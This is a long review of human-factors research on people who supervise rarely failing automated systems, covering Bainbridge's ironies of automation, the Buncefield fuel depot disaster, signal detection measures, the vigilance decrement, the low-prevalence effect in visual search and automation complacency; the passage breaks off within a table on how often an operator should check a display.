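# How people perform when they supervise automated systems that rarely fail

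## What is left for people when a machine does most of the work

In supervisory control, a machine performs a task and a person oversees it, and may correct the machine or take over from it. Pilots work this way with an autopilot, and control-room staff with a refinery or a pipeline. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, call the person in this role the operator. If the system rarely fails, the operator spends nearly every shift waiting for a failure that may not happen for months. When the system does fail, the operator has to notice, work out what is wrong and fix it, sometimes within minutes.

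One night at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, gives an idea of the job. *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority, the two bodies that regulated major industrial hazards in England and Wales, describes what happened. Petrol had been flowing into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, since 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005. A control room screen displayed the level measured by a gauge in the tank. At 03:05 the displayed level stopped rising, but the tank kept filling. Three alarms that staff usually relied on used the same gauge, so none of them sounded. A separate switch that should have closed the pipeline valves also failed. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and shortly after six the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

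For two and a half hours, the evidence available to the supervisors was a gauge reading that had stopped changing. They had one screen, which could show only one tank in full at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. They worked twelve-hour shifts without fixed breaks and had other duties. Nobody had told them that the flow in the pipeline had increased from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, but overfilling was rare. The depot relied on alarms to prevent it and, if the alarms failed, on people who had got used to relying on the alarms instead of watching the tank levels themselves.

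### Bainbridge's argument

The predicament was well known by then. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had set it out 22 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), reasoning step by step about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a situation whose result is the opposite of what one would expect.

In "Ironies of Automation," Bainbridge argues that designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient and want to replace them. Designers automate what they can, and operators are left with the tasks that designers cannot think how to automate, which may not make a sensible job. Operators have to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

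Operators who take over from an automated system need manual skill and knowledge of the process, which people acquire and keep through use. Operators who only watch get little practice, so their skills fade, and they lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who have to step in suddenly have no time to do this. They also take over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge concluded that operators need to be more skilled and less loaded than average at that moment, but automation has left them less practised and the fault has given them more to do.

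Bainbridge wrote that people cannot keep effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm therefore has to do the watching, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it can correct no further. *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review by Strauch that borrows Bainbridge's title, describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet on its way from Taipei to San Francisco. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit and disengaged. The aircraft then went into a spiralling dive, and the pilots recovered it seconds before it would have hit the water.

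Bainbridge thought another difficulty more serious. A computer can take account of more factors than an operator, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and it is hard to see on what grounds he should overrule a system that was installed because it does the job better than he does. She called this "an impossible task". Her argument holds where the person and the machine use the same data and the machine interprets them better, but it is too strong as a general rule. A border officer who hears a traveller's answers has evidence that a face-matching algorithm lacks, and can be right to overrule it even if it is better at matching faces.

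She therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Fewer of the claims in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" had been tested by 1983 than the paper's later standing suggests. For the half-hour limit on sustained attention, she cited Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, on the vigilance decrement, which is the decline in detection over the course of a watch. Studies that Edwards and Lees collected in 1974 had compared process operators making a step change to a plant's output. Experienced operators brought the output smoothly to the new level with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. Wickens and Kessel, as Strauch reports, had found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when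 they monitored an automatic one. Other results were mixed. Bainbridge cited a 1981 study by Ephrath and Young, which found that control was better by hand when there was a single variable to manage, but better with the autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where there was more to do.

Bainbridge based the rest of her argument on experience of process control. She cited no study for the claim that years of watching turn a practised operator back into an inexperienced one. The comparison of novices with veterans does not establish it, because it did not follow the same people over time. She reported only "some concern" that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their manual days, which their successors would not have. Her evidence on morale included one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. These claims are plausible,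 coming from someone who knew the work, but each still needed to be tested separately.

### Three supervisory jobs

Bainbridge wrote mostly about operators who monitor a continuous process, and a pilot watching an autopilot has the same kind of job. They follow a changing state rather than decide separate cases. Their skill is knowing what state the process is in, where it is heading and where to look next. When the machine fails, they have to do its work themselves.

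Human review is a different kind of work, in which a person checks individual decisions that a machine has made or proposed, before or while they take effect. One example is an officer checking the verdicts of an eGate, an automated passport gate that compares a traveller's face with a stored passport image and opens if they match. Each case arrives complete, with two images and a verdict, so the officer need not remember the previous one. The work takes a good eye for faces and some willingness to disagree with the verdict, but no skill at steering.

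Some people handle the cases that a machine does not resolve. Neal (2024), then the independent inspector of borders, describes this job at British airports in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*. Referrals officers sit at a desk, where they question passengers whom the gates have not accepted and examine their documents. The job is busy, with up to six officers at peak times, and gives constant practice, but on an unusual selection of passengers. At Luton and Stansted, many were there only because Home Office systems still held their old, unsuccessful applications for residence. An impostor whom the gates accept never reaches the desk, so an officer can spend a whole day on referrals and learn nothing about the people the gates let through.

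Human-factors researchers compare such arrangements by their degree of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each of them slightly or almost completely. An autopilot automates all four to a high degree within its range, though the pilot can disconnect it. Face matching automates gathering and analysis to a high degree, but how far it automates the last two depends on the gate. If the gate waits for the officer's approval, the machine only proposes. If the gate opens unless the officer intervenes, the machine decides and acts, and the officer, looking at the same two faces, has only a few seconds to veto the decision. A system with referrals completes all four functions for the cases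 it accepts and passes the others, after analysis, to a person who decides and acts.

The scale describes who does what, but it may not predict how well people will do their part. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### Hits, misses and readiness to report

Suppose an eGate has let through 10,000 travellers, 10 of them impostors, and an officer reviews every case. Each of the 10 is a false acceptance, which means the machine passed a case it should have stopped. Prevalence is the share of cases in which the event to be detected is present, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The officer might get the following results, which are invented for illustration.

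| | Impostor | Genuine traveller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer reports an impostor | 7 hits | 100 false alarms | 107 |
| Officer reports nothing | 3 misses | 9,890 correct passes | 9,893 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

A hit is detecting an event that is present, a miss is failing to detect one, and a false alarm is reporting an event that is absent. This officer has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, yet 100 of the 107 people the officer suspects are innocent. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the officer is right in just under 99% of cases, while one who caught no one and waved everybody through would be right in 99.9%.

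A hit rate also mixes two things that call for different remedies. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well an observer can tell events from non-events, whatever the readiness to say yes. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting an event. If the evidence in both kinds of case follows bell curves of equal width, which is the usual assumption, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

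where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For this officer that gives 0.52 − (−2.33) = 2.85. Now let the same officer demand more evidence before stopping anyone, so that false alarms drop from 100 to 10 and hits from 7 to 4. The result is a d′ of 2.84, practically the same. The officer can tell faces apart as well as before and misses twice as many impostors. A manager who looked only at the misses might order training in face comparison, which is not what changed.

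The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that human review finds and corrects. In the table it is at most 70%, and lower if some of the seven impostors leave the hall before anyone stops them. The denominator is the number of errors the machine makes, so a better gate that passed one impostor in 10,000 travellers instead of ten would give the officer a tenth as many to catch.

Counts like these work for a series of separate cases. A continuous process, such as petrol flowing into a tank overnight, does not divide into events and non-events, so the time between a failure and its discovery is often a more useful measure.

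### What accident records leave out

An operator's past record usually contains too few failures to give a reliable estimate of their hit rate, the share of failures they catch. If an operator catches seven failures out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true hit rate runs from about 35% to 93%. An operator who has met three failures in a career and caught all three has a perfect record, but someone who misses six in ten on average would have the same record about one time in sixteen.

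Many misses also never come to light. An impostor who has walked through a gate has no reason to report it, so the miss is easier to overlook than an overflowing tank. Neal's inspectors saw no checks on how effectively officers were deployed overall, and thought the Border Force would find it difficult to be sure that officers were not missing passengers in need of protection. Small failures go unrecorded too. According to the Competent Authority, the depot's defects log included none of the 14 occasions on which the Buncefield gauge stuck, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Staff tended not to log faults they could clear quickly.

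Accidents that investigators do examine in depth have a different limitation, which is that they don't show how often the same people perform well. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst in Michigan, and for over 17 hours the operators in a control centre in Edmonton, Canada, took the alarms for a harmless break in the flow. They restarted the pumps twice, sending more oil into the river. Strauch rightly uses the case to show that supervisors called in to help can be as confused as the operators, but it doesn't show how many other alarms the same people read correctly. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, found that Bainbridge's ironies had persisted through three decades of faster and more reliable technology, but they also relied on published or reported cases and acknowledged that they could not say how widespread the problems were.

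The bias can also understate what operators contribute. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that technical systems work mostly because people keep compensating for design flaws, and that the field has traditionally learned from failures rather than successes. They rely on examples, such as operating-theatre teams who rearranged a monitoring display before every operation to make it usable, and have no count of how often such adjustments prevent harm. But a fault that an operator corrects in ten seconds may well leave no record, and the same is true of a fault that goes unnoticed and happens to do no damage. Calculating a hit rate requires knowing how many faults there were, and the surest way to know that is to introduce them deliberately.

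## How well people detect events that almost never happen

Experiments with deliberately introduced events have found two separate effects: people get worse at detecting events over the course of a watch (the vigilance decrement), and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Someone who supervises a reliable machine for a whole shift faces both. A break may restore a tired observer, but it does not address the low-prevalence effect, because failures remain just as rare.

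### Hours on watch

The psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic vigilance experiment in 1948. British military personnel watched a clock-like device whose pointer moved round in single steps. Occasionally the pointer made a double step, which they had to report. Each double step was over in a moment, so anyone whose attention had drifted missed it. Detection fell by about 10 to 15% after the first half hour, then more slowly until the end of the two-hour session. Observers also took longer to report the double steps they did see. Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from Mackworth's work, but his observers still caught most of the double steps in their second hour.

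Mackworth found that people did better when they worked for shorter periods, took breaks or received feedback. Amphetamines also helped for a short time. Any explanation of why performance declines over time has to account for these results.

Monitoring may be hard work that uses up attention faster than people can restore it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites several studies that found monitoring stressful and mentally demanding, even though the person doing it appeared idle. Depleted attention would explain why breaks help, but it is less clear why feedback would also help, since it doesn't give people a rest.

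Boredom may also explain why people miss rare events. People in the studies that Gouraud and colleagues reviewed spent between 24% and 60% of their time thinking about something other than the task, and their minds wandered more when the task was long, easy or monotonous. In one of these studies, Casner and Schooler had pilots fly the approach to an airport in a simulator and asked them at set moments what they were thinking about. The pilots thought more about unrelated matters when they had more automation and nothing to do, although they could have used the time to plan the rest of the flight. Gouraud and colleagues argue that theories that treat vigilance as effortful do not predict this. But fatigue could also make people's minds wander, and asking them only what they are thinking about does not show whether the fatigue or the mind wandering came first.

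An observer who begins a watch expecting frequent signals soon learns that they are rare, and may also start to require more evidence before reporting one. Baddeley and Colquhoun found in 1969 that the probability of a signal affected only this criterion in vigilance tasks, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. But people seem to become worse at telling signals from non-signals as a watch goes on, according to work going back to Mackworth that Gouraud and colleagues cite. A shifting criterion can therefore explain some of the decrement, but probably not all of it.

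Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to paid work. One reason for doubt is that signals at work may last longer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance experiments, where signals come and go, with radiology, where an image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Mackworth's observers missed the double step if their attention lapsed for the two seconds around it, but the same lapse only delays a radiologist by two seconds. Pilots of highly automated aircraft are in a position closer to that of Mackworth's observers, but the evidence about them comes largely from incident reports. Mosier and colleagues searched NASA's database of aviation incidents and found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of those where they suspected too much reliance on automation. Such a failure can happen in the first five minutes, so this figure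 doesn't show that vigilance declines over time. A proper test would compare detection early and late in ordinary shifts, using events whose timing the researchers know.

Employers have set time limits anyway. The US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport checkpoints, allowed its officers 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray screen, but researchers planning to test that limit in 2015 found its origin unclear. Officers at eGates also have time limits. Such limits are sensible precautions, but the evidence for the exact number of minutes is weaker than such a precise figure implies.

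### Rare targets

For decades, most laboratory studies of visual search included a target in about half the images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested what happens when targets are rare, as weapons are in luggage and tumours are in mammograms. Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects, and each image stayed in view until they answered. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. The group later repeated the experiment with X-ray images of baggage, and participants missed 20% of targets when half the images contained one and 46% when 2% did.

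These participants were untrained volunteers with nothing at stake, and they learned after each answer whether it was right. Professionals might do better, so Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested transportation security officers who had just finished their training. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers examined X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common. The officers detected weapons better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. Practice may have contributed to the improvement, since the fourth set came late. Because the officers were new to the job and worked on test images, the experiment doesn't show how experienced screeners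 would perform at a checkpoint.

The closest thing to a test in ordinary work comes from breast screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) took 100 mammograms whose true status they knew, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and added them under fictitious names to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer rare, and its prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported noticing that a case was out of place. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers,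 and the other eight were each found by at least one.

The lesions were therefore visible, and fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the better result came from three hours of continuous reading. But the two settings differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the laboratory sent no woman for further tests, so the radiologists had less reason to avoid one. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients. That is a fair point about effort, but it does not address the different consequences of a false alarm. The 30% figure also does not estimate how many cancers the hospital missed overall, because the researchers chose cases of varied difficulty, including some that an earlier reader had passed as normal.

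False-alarm rates on the 50 normal cases were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be chance. Combined with the hit rates, these give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If readers in the clinic had changed only their criterion and kept the laboratory's sensitivity, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers at the clinic's false-alarm rate. Some of the remaining gap in miss rates may be a real loss of sensitivity, but it may also be noise, because there were only 50 cancers and each was read by one person in the clinic.

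Performance may get much worse when targets appear less than 1% of the time. Testing this takes a huge number of trials, which Mitroff and Biggs, then at Duke University, got from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on luggage. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, an account from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that 30 of the game's 78 forbidden items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) reports that the detection rate closely followed the logarithm of item frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), meaning that it fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time an item became ten times rarer.

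Players searched for all 78 items in the same game, so a general tendency to pass bags as clear would have reduced detection of common items too. Players seem instead to have adjusted to the frequency of each item separately. This matters in jobs where some types of target are much rarer than targets overall. Cancer may be present in 0.5% of mammograms, but architectural distortion, one of its signs, appears in fewer than 0.05%. The game is limited as evidence about such jobs because players chose to play it and risked nothing. They may also have missed rare items because they didn't know what the items looked like, which a trained screener should know even without having seen one in a real bag.

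### Why people miss them

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that an observer in a search task decides both whether an item is a target and when to stop looking. When targets are rare, the observer may need more evidence before calling something a target, may stop searching before looking at the target, or both.

There is strong evidence that people adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a condition where targets were present in 1 to 30% of trials with one where they were present in 40 to 60%. The criterion was stricter in the rare condition by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The shift in criterion was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Its direction is more certain than its average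 size, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. In most of the rare conditions, targets appeared in 2 to 5% of trials, which is far above the failure rate of a machine that fails once in ten thousand cases.

Experimenters may also exaggerate the shift by telling people after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was there. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was almost one standard deviation larger in experiments with feedback on every trial than in experiments with none. In some tasks the low-prevalence effect disappears without feedback. Papesh and colleagues, who asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face, found the effect only when they gave feedback. *When experience does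 not promote expertise* reports that security professionals missed rare fake IDs, and that explicit feedback again shifted people's criterion. Most operators never get such feedback, because nobody knows the right answer at the time. Their criterion may therefore shift less than in laboratory experiments, but the mammography result suggests that the effect probably persists at work.

People who expect to find nothing also stop looking sooner. Eye-movement studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls. But haste seems to be at most part of the explanation for missed targets. When Wolfe and colleagues gave participants "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, they took longer but missed just as many targets, possibly because they had already decided and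 were only waiting to press the key. Further evidence comes from a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target, described in an abstract that Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. Observers became too ready to report targets and made more false alarms, but they did not answer "present" any faster, as people usually do when their criterion shifts this way.

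People can also miss a rare target through a motor error, since someone who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row may press it again while noticing the target. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They had 20 young adults search for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, without feedback. Ten could press a key during the next trial to reverse their last answer. The other ten could not, and they missed 10% of targets when half the trials contained one and 31% when only 2% did. Those who could correct themselves missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Before corrections, they had missed 27% of the rare targets, so they caught well over half of their own misses within a trial. Of all corrections, 94% turned a miss into a hit.

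The participants who could not correct their responses also slowed down after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them they had missed it. Their hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 3.7 at both prevalences, which is consistent with a pure shift in criterion. The same rates could come from people requiring more evidence before they report a target or from people pressing the usual key out of habit, and only the results with the correction key distinguished these two explanations.

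Fleck and Mitroff went too far in concluding that low prevalence might not be a general cause of misses. In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied with a paper whose title states the finding, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that slips matter much in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image, compared with under three seconds in their task. They cited a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues, in which prevalence had no significant effect on the accuracy of people reading medical images. But Gur's measure of accuracy combined results over all possible criteria for calling a case diseased, so it would not reveal a change of criterion. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a criterion shift.

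Where people look first may also contribute to the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) inserted known targets, with feedback, into a search for rare letters. This reduced the effect, mostly for the letters they inserted often. Eye tracking showed that participants had begun to look towards shapes that resembled the frequent targets, but had not inspected more items or relaxed their criterion. Such a tendency to look towards certain shapes would also help explain why players of Airport Scanner missed particular items rather than items in general.

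These findings concern images that arrive one at a time. Some of the causes cannot apply directly to an operator watching a tank level, who has no "absent" key to press and no image to leave early. But people also miss rare events on continuous displays. In a simulation of video surveillance with several cameras, described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and a smaller share when threats were more frequent.

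### What a perfect observer would miss

Missing rare targets is partly what a sensible observer should do. Suppose someone has to decide whether a target is present on uncertain evidence, and wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible. Reporting a target is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. If p is the prevalence and correct answers cost nothing, the best rule is to report a target when the evidence is more than β times as likely with a target present as without one, where

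β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

A higher β is a stricter criterion. The table shows the results for an observer with a d′ of 2, assuming that the signal and noise distributions are normal and have equal variance.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
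| 1% | 99 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

The observer's eyesight and effort are the same in all three rows. In 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence, there are 100 targets. An observer who minimizes total errors, counting misses and false alarms equally, finds 10 targets, misses 90 and raises 5 false alarms. That is 95 errors, only slightly fewer than the 100 the observer would make by never reporting a target. An observer who insists on finding 84 targets makes almost 1,600 errors, nearly all of them false alarms.

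In most jobs where people look for rare dangers, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, the looser criterion is the right one despite the false alarms. But observers experience the consequences of these errors differently from the public. A screener who stops a harmless bag holds up the queue and hears about it immediately, while the owner of a missed knife usually leaves the airport without anyone finding out. Unless managers say how many false alarms they will accept for each extra hit, each observer has to guess.

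The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues were much more willing to report cancer than would be best if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. Under the same assumptions, their results in the clinic correspond to a β of about 1.2. At 1% prevalence, this is the best criterion for someone who considers a miss about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors were equally bad, radiologists with the same ability to tell cancers from normal cases should have reported fewer than one in a hundred cancers, but these radiologists reported 70 in a hundred. Their β roughly doubled between the laboratory and the clinic, whereas an ideal observer who weighed the two errors the same way in both settings would have raised it 99-fold. These figures are rough and come from a few cases, but they do not suggest that the radiologists had stopped caring about missing cancers.

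A high miss rate on rare targets is therefore poor evidence of negligence. An investigator who shows a missed tumour to a panel that knows there is something to find has changed the prevalence, and some of the panel will see it easily. A fairer question is whether colleagues with the same workload would have found it without knowing that a target was coming. The calculation does not excuse every miss, because it assumes that observers use all the evidence available, and someone who stops searching halfway through an image has not done that. It also does not establish whether the employer was right to accept the miss rate that the job produces.

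### What helps

Mackworth's breaks and shorter spells address fatigue and boredom, and they remain the obvious remedy for the vigilance decrement. Rotation works similarly but requires people who can do several jobs. US checkpoint officers trained for all six checkpoint duties, and the researchers who questioned the 30-minute limit also asked whether specialists at the X-ray screen would do better. Neither breaks nor rotation makes the target less rare, so even a rested observer still has reason to expect no target.

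The low-prevalence effect has been harder to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists the remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slowing responses, having people search in pairs, and mixing frequent targets with the rare ones. Only one of the seven experiments produced a method that raised detection of the rare targets. In that experiment, participants had short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback, followed by long stretches with few targets and no feedback. The bursts seem to give people an expectation of how common targets are, and without feedback they have little to correct it. This fits the 2013 experiment with newly trained officers, in which the improvement lasted into the fifth set of bags. Hopkin suggests that officers might look through a simulated stockpile of weapons before screening real luggage.

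Bursts also raised false alarms, as the theory predicts. They make the observer act as if targets were more common than they are, which shifts the criterion without changing sensitivity. The extra false alarms are acceptable if the employer has the staff to search more bags, but not if they pile up until supervisors press people to clear them faster. Deliberately misleading feedback has a similar effect. When Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's misses in a mammography task in 2025, participants became too ready to report cancer. Honest feedback on every trial is harmful if targets are rare, since it mostly teaches people that there is nothing to find. Paying people more for finding rare targets helps to some extent, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* prevalence influenced searchers more than reward did.

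Inserted targets can also give screeners something to find regularly, as when airports project fictional threats into X-ray images. The 2026 experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that such a programme has to cover the types of target that matter, because frequent practice on one type did little to improve detection of another. Inserted targets are also not always the best use of screeners' time. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

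Double reading works best when the readers judge separately. If two readers each found 70% of cancers, their misses were independent, and a report from either counted, together they would find 91%. If each also gave false alarms on 20% of healthy cases, the pair would do so on 36%. Real readers gain less because a faint lesion is hard for both to see. Still, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found in 2021 that double reading reduced misses in a laboratory search of mammograms at low prevalence.

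One recent approach changes the question people answer. In the three experiments in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, participants picked the item most similar to a target on every trial, even when there was no target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect shrank dramatically without any training. Participants could not fall into a habit of answering "absent" because that was not an option. At a checkpoint, however, somebody would still have to decide whether the most suspicious object in each bag was a weapon, and weapons would be as rare as before.

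## How a reliable machine leads people to check less

Operators who supervise a machine can usually choose how often to look at its display, unlike participants in visual search experiments, who have to look at every image before they can answer. As long as the machine works, nothing bad happens if they hardly look at it. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its risks warrant, so that the operator misses a failure or finds it late.

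Complacency can sustain itself. When a machine works well, operators come to trust it and check it less often. They then notice fewer of its errors, so the machine seems more reliable than it is, and they see no reason to check more often.

Suppose an operator notices every failure and has seen none in 300 hours. If the machine failed once every 100 hours on average, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%, so the operator can reasonably conclude that it fails less often than that. An operator who notices only a third of failures would need 900 hours without seeing one to draw the same conclusion. Operators can't make this correction without knowing what share of failures they miss.

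The loop breaks when failures reveal themselves, as an overflowing tank does and an impostor at an eGate does not.

### Steady and changing reliability

The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a drifting marker on target by hand and moved fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. Meanwhile, an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones it missed.

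The routine detected 14 of every 16 malfunctions at its high setting and 9 at its low setting. It stayed at one setting for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine never changed were much worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, report that participants detected about a third of these malfunctions when reliability was constant and about four fifths when it varied.

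This experiment supports the loop less strongly than it first appears to. It compared steady machines with changeable ones, and one of the steady machines performed poorly, missing nearly half of all malfunctions. Participants may have settled into a routine because nothing about the machine changed, whether or not they thought it was good. Other work does point to reliability itself. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people who did the task by hand.

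Parasuraman and colleagues also had people monitor the system without the tracking and fuel tasks. These participants detected failures very efficiently, and equally well whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. Trust in the machine therefore produced complacency only when people also had other tasks to do.

### The first failure

When an automated routine misses one malfunction in eight, the operator regularly sees that it can fail. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) instead had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. One group performed all three flight tasks together, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task like the one Mackworth had used.

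People who had all three tasks were worse at detecting the single automation failure than at detecting engine malfunctions when they had manual control. More of them noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. The loop predicts this decline, since a late failure follows a longer period of reliable operation. But Molloy and Parasuraman found the same decline in the simple vigilance task, where an ordinary vigilance decrement would explain it. Only the group that had no task but monitoring the engines detected late failures as well as early ones. Tiredness alone cannot easily explain this pattern, because they watched the engine display for just as long.

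People cope worse with the first failure of a machine that has always worked than with later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Someone who has never seen the machine fail has little reason to expect a failure and may not know what one looks like on the display. After the first failure, people know the machine can fail and have seen what that looks like. An experiment with dozens of failures per session therefore mostly measures how people deal with a machine they already know is faulty, and probably overstates how well they would catch the first failure of a reliable one.

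The effect is also hard to study because each participant has only one first failure. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) collected more data from each participant by following them over three sessions, in which they flew a simulated aircraft by hand, monitored several displays and had a single automation failure to detect. Merritt and colleagues report that, in this study, monitoring was less effective when people trusted the system more. This is direct evidence that trust and checking are linked, but it is a correlation. People who pay little attention to a display might also report trusting it because they have seen nothing go wrong.

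### Competition for attention

Parasuraman and Manzey's review explains the effect mainly by competition between tasks. In their account, operators have limited attention to divide among several tasks. Manual work gets worse as soon as they neglect it, while an automated task usually carries on as before. Operators therefore shift attention to the manual tasks, and after each period without trouble they have more reason to think this was a good decision. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it.

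Eye-tracking studies partly support this account. In one study that Merritt and colleagues review, operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process, and two other studies found much the same. Two attempts to eliminate complacency by putting that part in the middle of the screen failed, so people can evidently have a display in front of them while attending to something else.

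The task that competes for an operator's attention can be unrelated to the job. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the person supervising it had been looking at a phone, according to US investigators. Merritt and colleagues point out that an operator with too much to do may neglect even a machine they distrust, because something else is more urgent. Telling that operator to be more sceptical would do little, but taking away some of their other work might help a good deal.

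### How often an operator should look

If attention is limited, looking less often at a reliable machine may be the right thing to do. Moray and Inagaki made this objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They argued that a missed failure does not show complacency, because even an operator who divides attention optimally will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one occurs. To call an operator complacent, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that the operator looked less often.

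Take an operator with two displays and time for 110 looks an hour. One display shows fuel levels, which need correcting by hand 20 times an hour. The other shows an automated process that fails once in five hours, or 0.2 times an hour. If the operator looks at a display n times an hour at even intervals, a problem there waits on average 30/n minutes before the operator sees it. With r problems an hour, and a cost of c for each minute of waiting, the expected cost per hour is

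30 × r × c / n.

The total for the two displays is lowest when the number of looks at each is proportional to √(r × c). The table shows the result for the automated display, and its last column gives the share of failures the operator would notice within two minutes.

| Cost of a minute's delay, compared with the fuel display | Best number of looks per hour | Time between looks | Failures noticed within two minutes |
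|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 | 6 minutes | 33% |
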